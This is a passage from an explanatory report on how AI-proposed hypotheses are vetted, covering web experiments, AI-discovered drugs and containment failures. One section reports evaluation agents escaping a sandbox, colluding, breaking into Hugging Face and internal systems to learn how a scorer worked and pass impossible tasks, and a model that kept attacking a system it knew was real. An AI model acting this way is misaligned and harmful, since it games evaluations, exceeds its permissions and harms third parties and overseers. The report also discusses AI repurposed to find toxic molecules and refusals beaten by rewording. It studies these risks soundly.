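Five professors judged ten hypotheses about what makes an argument persuasive in an online forum, each rating five of them, for a total of 25 ratings. These counts come from the appendix; the abstract mentions 25 hypotheses. The professors called the hypothesis moderately or strongly novel in 88% of the ratings and recommended pursuing it in 76% (the abstract gives 70%).

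The professors saw each hypothesis together with its experiments and results, so they were not vetting ideas before a test. Their ratings may also overstate how new the system's ideas usually are, because the researchers chose the ten from a set they already considered novel. The researchers searched the literature for all the significant hypotheses and found that about 40% were undocumented.

The live test used a different idea, about sign-up forms on a large consumer brand's website. ExperiGen had found that forms did better when they were centred on the page with a soft shadow around them. The company split its traffic evenly between the existing version and one with the new design. The new version brought in about 15,100 sign-ups, compared with 3,400 for the old one, an increase of 344%.

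The gap is too large to be chance, but the design features may not explain all of it. In the earlier data, centred forms in the middle of a page had a sign-up rate of 0.97%, only about a quarter higher than the 0.78% for off-centre forms. Vertical position mattered much more, since 6.7% of visitors saw forms near the top and only 0.8% saw those at the bottom. If the new version also moved the form somewhere more visible, that could account for much of the gain. Kohavi often warns that surprisingly large effects usually turn out to be errors, so the company should repeat the test and change one feature at a time.

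Even if the whole effect is real, one success can't show whether ExperiGen does better than the staff at Microsoft or Google, because a system whose ideas work only 10% of the time could also succeed in a single test.

### What each stage of drug development can catch

A drug has to pass many more checks than a web page. Regulators leave much of early discovery to the companies and rely on the later stages in this table.

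| Stage | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target, usually a protein | Proteins with no link to the disease | Proteins that change with the disease but don't cause it |
| Tests on molecules and cells | Molecules that don't affect the target or that poison cells | Effects that depend on the whole body |
| Animal studies | Organ damage and poor absorption | Differences between animals and people |
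| Phase 1, usually dozens of people | Early side effects and doses that people can't tolerate | Lack of benefit to patients |
| Phase 2, up to a few hundred patients | Drugs that clearly don't work | Small benefits and uncommon side effects |
| Phase 3, often thousands of patients | Drugs that are no better than a placebo or existing treatment | Very rare or delayed harm |

Late failures cost far more than early ones. In 2016, Joseph DiMasi and colleagues estimated from confidential company data that trials cost an average of about $25 million for each drug entering phase 1, $59 million for each entering phase 2 and $255 million for each entering phase 3. Trials of a drug that fails at the end of phase 3 therefore cost about 13 times as much as trials of one that fails in phase 1. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate of $671 million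 and almost 11 years for all three phases, including the cost of failed projects and capital. Fewer than 5% of these drugs get through all three.

Trials of ineffective drugs can also harm patients. A person who spends a year in one may have side effects without any benefit and miss the chance to try something better.

### AI-discovered drugs in trials

In a 2024 study, Jayatunga and colleagues looked at more than 100 companies built around AI and found that 75 of their drugs and vaccines had entered trials since 2015, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. Most were still in trials in 2023, so the success rates cover only a minority of them.

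| Phase | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | 95% confidence interval | Historical industry rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 of 24 (87.5%) | 68% to 97% | 40% to 65% |
| 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12% to 74% | About 40% |

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains why results may differ between the phases. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, including its safety and how the body absorbs and removes it. Phase 2 tests the hypothesis that acting on the target helps patients. This would suggest that AI has helped companies make better molecules but not choose better targets. Phase 2 results are therefore more relevant for judging AI that proposes hypotheses.

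Ten drugs are too few to settle the question. If the true success rate for AI-discovered drugs in phase 2 were 60%, there would be a 17% chance of four or fewer successes in ten, and if it were 20%, a 12% chance of four or more. The comparison rate is also uncertain. The industry group BIO found that only 29% of drugs moved on from phase 2 between 2011 and 2020. Researchers would need results for about 140 AI-discovered drugs to reliably tell a 40% success rate from 29%.

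The phase 1 result is less likely to be luck, but it may reflect the kinds of drugs the companies chose. The count included existing drugs for which AI had suggested a new use, and such drugs have usually already passed safety tests. Andreas Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, object that most AI projects deal with well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less common. A fair comparison would match each AI-discovered drug with one of the same type found without AI.

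*A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely, both for drugs where AI only helped to find a starting molecule and for drugs where it played a part throughout. Many of the results also came from the companies themselves, which have reasons to publicise good news and say little about dropped projects.

Later reviews still rely on the 2024 count, and the results since then are mixed. The best known success is rentosertib, a drug from Insilico Medicine for a disease that scars the lungs. AI helped choose its target and design the molecule. *Redefining drug discovery* describes a phase 2a trial with 71 patients at 21 sites in China. Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. Each group had only about 18 patients, so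 the drug needs a larger trial.

Other projects have ended. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy, and that Exscientia stopped a cancer project after a competitor's results suggested that drugs of that type did not work well. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that another early AI-designed drug, DSP-1181, had a good safety record in phase 1, but its developers dropped it. It counts as a phase 1 success if a drug only has to complete the phase, but not if it has to go on to the next one. The same review concludes that AI-discovered drugs progress through trials at about the same rate as others.

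### Two proposals from BenevolentAI

The London company BenevolentAI proposed one drug that succeeded in patients and another that did not. Specialists had found both ideas convincing enough to pursue.

In early 2020, the company searched for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19 using a knowledge graph, a database that links drugs, proteins and diseases through facts taken from the scientific literature. Peter Richardson and colleagues described the search in *The Lancet* that February. They looked for drugs that block AAK1, a protein that helps viruses enter cells. The graph contained 378 such compounds, of which 47 were approved medicines and six blocked the protein strongly. Several of the six were cancer drugs with serious side effects, so the team proposed baricitinib, a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis.

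Large trials then tested the proposal. In a US trial of 1,033 hospital patients, all receiving the antiviral remdesivir, those who also took baricitinib recovered in a median of seven days instead of eight. The RECOVERY trial in the United Kingdom randomly assigned 8,156 patients to usual care with or without the drug. About 12% of those on baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of the others. The US regulator approved baricitinib for some hospital patients with COVID-19 in May 2022.

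A drug can pass its trials even if part of the reasoning behind it is wrong. The baricitinib trials showed that the drug helps, but not that it works by keeping the virus out of cells. Baricitinib also calms the immune system, which is how it treats arthritis, and other drugs that do this had already reduced deaths from severe COVID-19. BenevolentAI's researchers had expected this effect to help as well.

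The proposal was also unusually easy to test, because baricitinib was already an approved drug and the pandemic supplied thousands of patients within months.

BenevolentAI's eczema drug, BEN-2293, was a new molecule. The company's AI system had identified a family of proteins called Trk receptors as a target. They appeared to play a part in both itching and inflammation, so a cream that blocked them might treat both. The molecule blocked the receptors as intended, and it was safe in a phase 2a trial. But in April 2023 the company announced that the drug had not relieved itching or inflammation significantly better than a placebo.

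The main aim of that trial was to measure safety, so BenevolentAI could truthfully report that the drug had met its primary goal. Someone counting successes from company announcements could easily count the drug as one by mistake. The company stopped developing the drug itself and later cut many jobs.

In the eczema case, the molecule did what its designers wanted, but neither the laboratory tests nor the safety results from earlier stages could show that blocking Trk receptors does too little for patients. Scannell and Bosley's model predicts such failures when a laboratory test's results correlate only weakly with results in patients.

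### How many bad ideas people removed

None of these records shows what share of bad ideas human judgement removed. The table gives the closest available figures.

| Record | Removed before testing | Removed by testing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScientist | 3,771 of 4,879 ideas, by an AI system's scores | 1,087 of 1,108, many because of coding errors |
| Jr. AI Scientist | Some of about ten ideas per method, by people | The others, except for one |
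| Microsoft | Not published | About two-thirds of the ideas tested |
| Google and Bing | Not published | 80% to 90% of the ideas tested |
| AI-discovered drugs | Not published | 3 of 24 in phase 1 and 6 of 10 in phase 2 |

DeepScientist has the most complete record, but an AI system selected the ideas to test. If the 21 advances were the only good ideas, the system's scores removed 78% of the bad ones and the tests removed the other 22%. Choosing 1,108 ideas at random would have removed about the same share of bad ideas as the scores did, so judging the selection requires knowing how many good ideas the system also discarded.

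The 300 randomly chosen ideas allow a rough estimate. If none of them succeeded, the share of good ideas was probably below 1%, so the whole collection contained at most about 49 good ones. The scores therefore picked out between 43% and 100% of the good ideas while passing about 22% of the bad ones. In the yield formula, they multiplied the odds of a good idea by between 1.9 and 4.5, compared with 8 for the reviewers in the worked example.

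The online records can't support even this rough estimate for people, because skilled vetting and useless vetting could produce the same published success rate. Suppose 15% of the ideas that Bing tested were good. If its managers were as skilled as the reviewers in the worked example, only about 2% of the original proposals were good, and vetting raised that share to 15%. If the managers chose no better than chance, 15% of the original proposals were already good.

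In drug development, nobody outside the companies knows how many AI proposals chemists and doctors rejected before the first trial. BenevolentAI published how it narrowed 378 compounds to one, but it made most of the cuts using fixed criteria, such as whether a drug was already approved. Hardly any of the rejected compounds went into COVID-19 trials, so the list doesn't show how many would have failed.

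People also stop projects between trials, often for reasons unrelated to whether the drug works. Exscientia's managers dropped its cancer project based on evidence from a competitor's trial, so that failure could be attributed to either judgement or testing.

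## Cases in which the containment failed

Containment has worked when a company drops a web page that lost sales in a test, because the bad idea cost some money and went no further. In other cases, an AI system's actions or output got out of the research setting, or researchers showed how this could happen. Companies, critics and journalists reported these cases one at a time, so the cases show what can happen but not how often.

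### Systems that could act

The containment argument assumes that a proposal does nothing until someone acts on it, but an AI agent with tools can act without waiting for anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under test had broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies were running security evaluations, in which an agent has tools and instructions to break into a practice target, rather than using the agents to generate hypotheses.

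OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, an evaluation organisation, sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days to investigate.

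Many of the agents had impossible tasks and looked for a way to get a passing score without solving them. They assumed that the automatic scorer would check how they had reached an answer, and METR concluded that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not make that check, so the agents had acted on a false hypothesis that nobody had vetted.

The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack. Agents went on to attack OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July, when a security alert led the company to begin shutting down the evaluation. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. But the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not know how important those observations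 were, and the evaluations resumed after repairs.

OpenAI was not running its monitoring system, which scans agents' written reasoning, on these evaluations. The company estimates that the version it had in August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It now requires this monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or evaluation. Staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also paused some training and postponed its largest planned run, and it reports significant costs and delays to its research.

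OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, involving six runs. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner. At first, the models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

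| Model | What it reached | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One organisation's credentials and several hundred rows of its data | The model identified the system as real but did not stop for that reason |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 real systems that ran harmful software it had published, one of them at a security company | The public site that hosted the software removed it automatically after about an hour |
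| An internal research model | One company's online application | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, also lists a temporary halt in training, stronger security and organisational changes.

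Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about where they were. That explanation is weakest for Opus 4.7, which continued after identifying its target as real. The six runs are about one in 23,500 that Anthropic reviewed. Those agents had instructions to attack something, so the rate can't be used to estimate how often a research assistant would do the same.

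A system that only returns text could not have done any of this by itself, because it has no tools for reaching another computer. Both companies had also left out safeguards they use in their public products. OpenAI later found that the public version's instructions and software could reduce its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold.

The incidents are more relevant to hypothesis generators that run code, such as Kosmos and DeepScientist, because those also depend on a sandbox. Even a text-only system can have direct effects if people run its code without reading it, and few researchers in the survey on AI coding assistants said they had read the code.

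METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A complete log would also give a first idea of how often such incidents happen. But investigations are expensive. The one at OpenAI, which concentrated on a single week, used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR also acknowledges that when drafting the report, it took into account the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

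### Ideas that are dangerous when they are right

Checking an idea for errors does not contain the danger if the idea is dangerous because it is correct, such as one for a new poison. Someone outside the laboratory may also act on the idea, and would check only that it worked.

In a demonstration of this problem published in 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals and their colleagues set software that normally designs medicines to look for toxic molecules instead. The work began as a thought experiment, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reports that the software listed about 40,000 candidates in under six hours, including known chemical warfare agents and new molecules predicted to be even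 more toxic.

The researchers made none of these molecules and withheld the operational details. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that they showed how easily someone could redirect such software, but not that the new molecules were toxic. The known agents on the list suggest that at least some of the predictions were right. A laboratory would normally test a sample of the others to estimate how many were toxic, but here that would mean making possible poisons.

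The researchers later briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Hendrix's *Researchers warn AI for drug discovery could make biochemical weapons* reports that their proposals included more ethics training for science and computing students. They also wanted an industry code of conduct under which companies would train their staff and secure their technology. These measures could reduce misuse within companies but would do little to stop someone who built similar software elsewhere.

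Developers can also train or instruct a hypothesis generator to refuse dangerous requests. Google's team used language models to write 1,200 dangerous research goals on 40 topics, and Co-Scientist rejected all of them. With no failures in 1,200 attempts, the true failure rate for requests of this kind is probably below 0.25%, or one in 400. But a malicious user can keep rewording a request. If one wording in 400 got through, someone who tried 300 independent wordings would have a slightly better than even chance of success.

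Google's team called this analysis preliminary. It covered dangerous goals, but not harmless goals that lead to dangerous hypotheses, which the team recognises as a separate risk. Because all the goals were dangerous, the analysis also couldn't measure how often the system refuses legitimate research. The team did not publish the goals because they are sensitive, but it offers them on request.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the underlying model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The second judgement is more relevant to hypothesis generators, since people use them to find new ideas.

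*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about new weapons. But the reviewers found that this conclusion depended heavily on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, with only three for chemical weapons. They were also concerned that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent check of this part of its assessment.

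Anthropic offers the model in two forms. Fable 5.1, the public version, blocks certain tasks in biology, while vetted users can apply for Mythos 5.1, which has fewer restrictions. Legitimate researchers may therefore need approval before they can ask for ideas in a sensitive field. When developers keep dangerous requests and molecules private, few outsiders can check how well the refusals work or how serious the danger is.

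### An announcement that came before the check

The containment argument also assumes that people check a proposal before they act on it, including before they announce it as a discovery. The false claim in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems began with a correct result. The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney had asked GPT-5 Pro about a problem that a website listed as open, and the model found a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used GPT-5 to search for solutions to all the problems listed as open.

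Sellke wrote on social media about ten problems that were "listed as open". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, described them in a later post as "previously unsolved". Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, objected right away, as The Decoder reported, and Weil's post has since disappeared. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, called the episode an embarrassing blunder. The main harm seems to have been embarrassment.

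Weil, not GPT-5, made this mistake by describing old solutions as new ones. Sawhney and Sellke had told GPT-5 to look for published solutions, and in their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) they describe its references as generally accurate. Checking the mathematics would not have caught the error, because the solutions were real. Someone had to compare the wording of the announcement with what the website meant by "open", or ask Bloom.

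Sawhney and Sellke corrected the record in a chapter published the following month. GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems and partial progress on ten others, and had contributed an idea that helped people settle one more. Even finding forgotten papers is useful. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on one of the listed problems before he found that somebody had solved it in 1976.

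AI systems have since solved some Erdős problems that really were open. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a collection of problems that Bloom selected, mentions three notable examples, including the unit distance conjecture. But Bloom cautions that many of the problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. Readers still can't judge the importance of such an announcement by the number of problems in it.

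Bloom could correct the claim about the Erdős problems quickly because he knew the list, whereas correcting the A-Lab's claim took years. Consulting a suitable specialist before an announcement would help in both situations. This might have taken one message for the Erdős problems, but in other fields it could take weeks, and a competitor might publish first.

### Generated data that look like confirmation

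Checking catches wrong ideas only if the evidence comes from a different source than the idea. In *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology*, Burger (2026) distinguishes AI-generated hypotheses from AI-generated data. Burger considers testing a false AI hypothesis no more damaging than following a mistaken human intuition. But if researchers analyse generated data as though they were measurements, an AI error can become part of the evidence.

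Suppose a laboratory measures a protein in ten patients and ten healthy people. The protein has nothing to do with the disease, but by chance its average is 0.3 standard deviations higher in the patients. With groups this small, a difference at least this large occurs about half the time (a p-value of about 0.50). The laboratory then uses a model trained on these 20 people to generate data for 90 more in each group. If the model reproduces the original averages and spread, the difference remains 0.3, but with 100 people in each group the p-value falls to about 0.03.

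The extra people add no new information about the disease, but they make a nonexistent effect look statistically significant. A second analyst who uses the same 200 records will get the same answer, so only new measurements from real people can reveal the mistake.

The problem is harder to notice when AI alters real data. Burger told Öz (2026), in *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist*, that this can happen during the long series of calculations that turns raw signals into a description of a biological process. For example, spatial transcriptomics measures gene activity at different places in a tissue, but the measurements are often incomplete, and a model can fill in the gaps. *From descriptive to generative* warns that researchers need to validate these generated signals independently before interpreting them as discoveries.

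These warnings describe a plausible way for a check to fail, but they don't establish how often such failures have produced false discoveries. Öz's real example is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and sometimes invents structures in regions without a fixed shape. Its developers reported this problem, and low confidence scores can alert users to it. Jr. AI Scientist, whose made-up experimental results raised its review scores, is a clearer case of invented evidence getting past a check.

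Burger would still allow generated data in some analyses, such as using an AI system to generate the chance results that a null model needs. If the generated values vary too much, a real effect may look ordinary, so researchers will miss some discoveries instead of announcing false ones. But if the values vary too little, chance differences will look exceptional, and researchers may announce false discoveries. Burger's argument assumes that the data are not obviously biased.

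A stricter rule would require new laboratory measurements for every finding that relies on generated data. Researchers would then lose some of the benefits of such data, including lower costs, faster research and fewer animal experiments.

### The cost in speed

The simplest way to stop an AI system from acting is to give it no tools and let it only make suggestions. The objection is that this is slower than a closed loop, in which the system runs an experiment, learns from the result and starts the next one without waiting for a person.

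Waiting for human approval slows a laboratory more when its experiments are short. If an experiment takes one day and a person needs three days to approve the next one, the laboratory can complete about 91 rounds a year instead of 365. If each experiment takes six weeks, the same delay reduces the number of rounds only from 8.7 to 8.1.

If someone had spent ten minutes approving each of DeepScientist's 1,108 tests, the work would have taken about 185 hours and, at $100 an hour, added about $18,500 to a project that cost roughly $100,000. The delays could matter more than the money, because the system would have to stop whenever the reviewer was asleep or busy.

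A laboratory can avoid most of these delays by approving a range of experiments in advance, as the Chalmers team did for its yeast robots. The protection then depends on the system staying within that range, which is easier to ensure for robots with a fixed set of chemicals than for software with a network connection. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the July evaluations, but the agents still got out.
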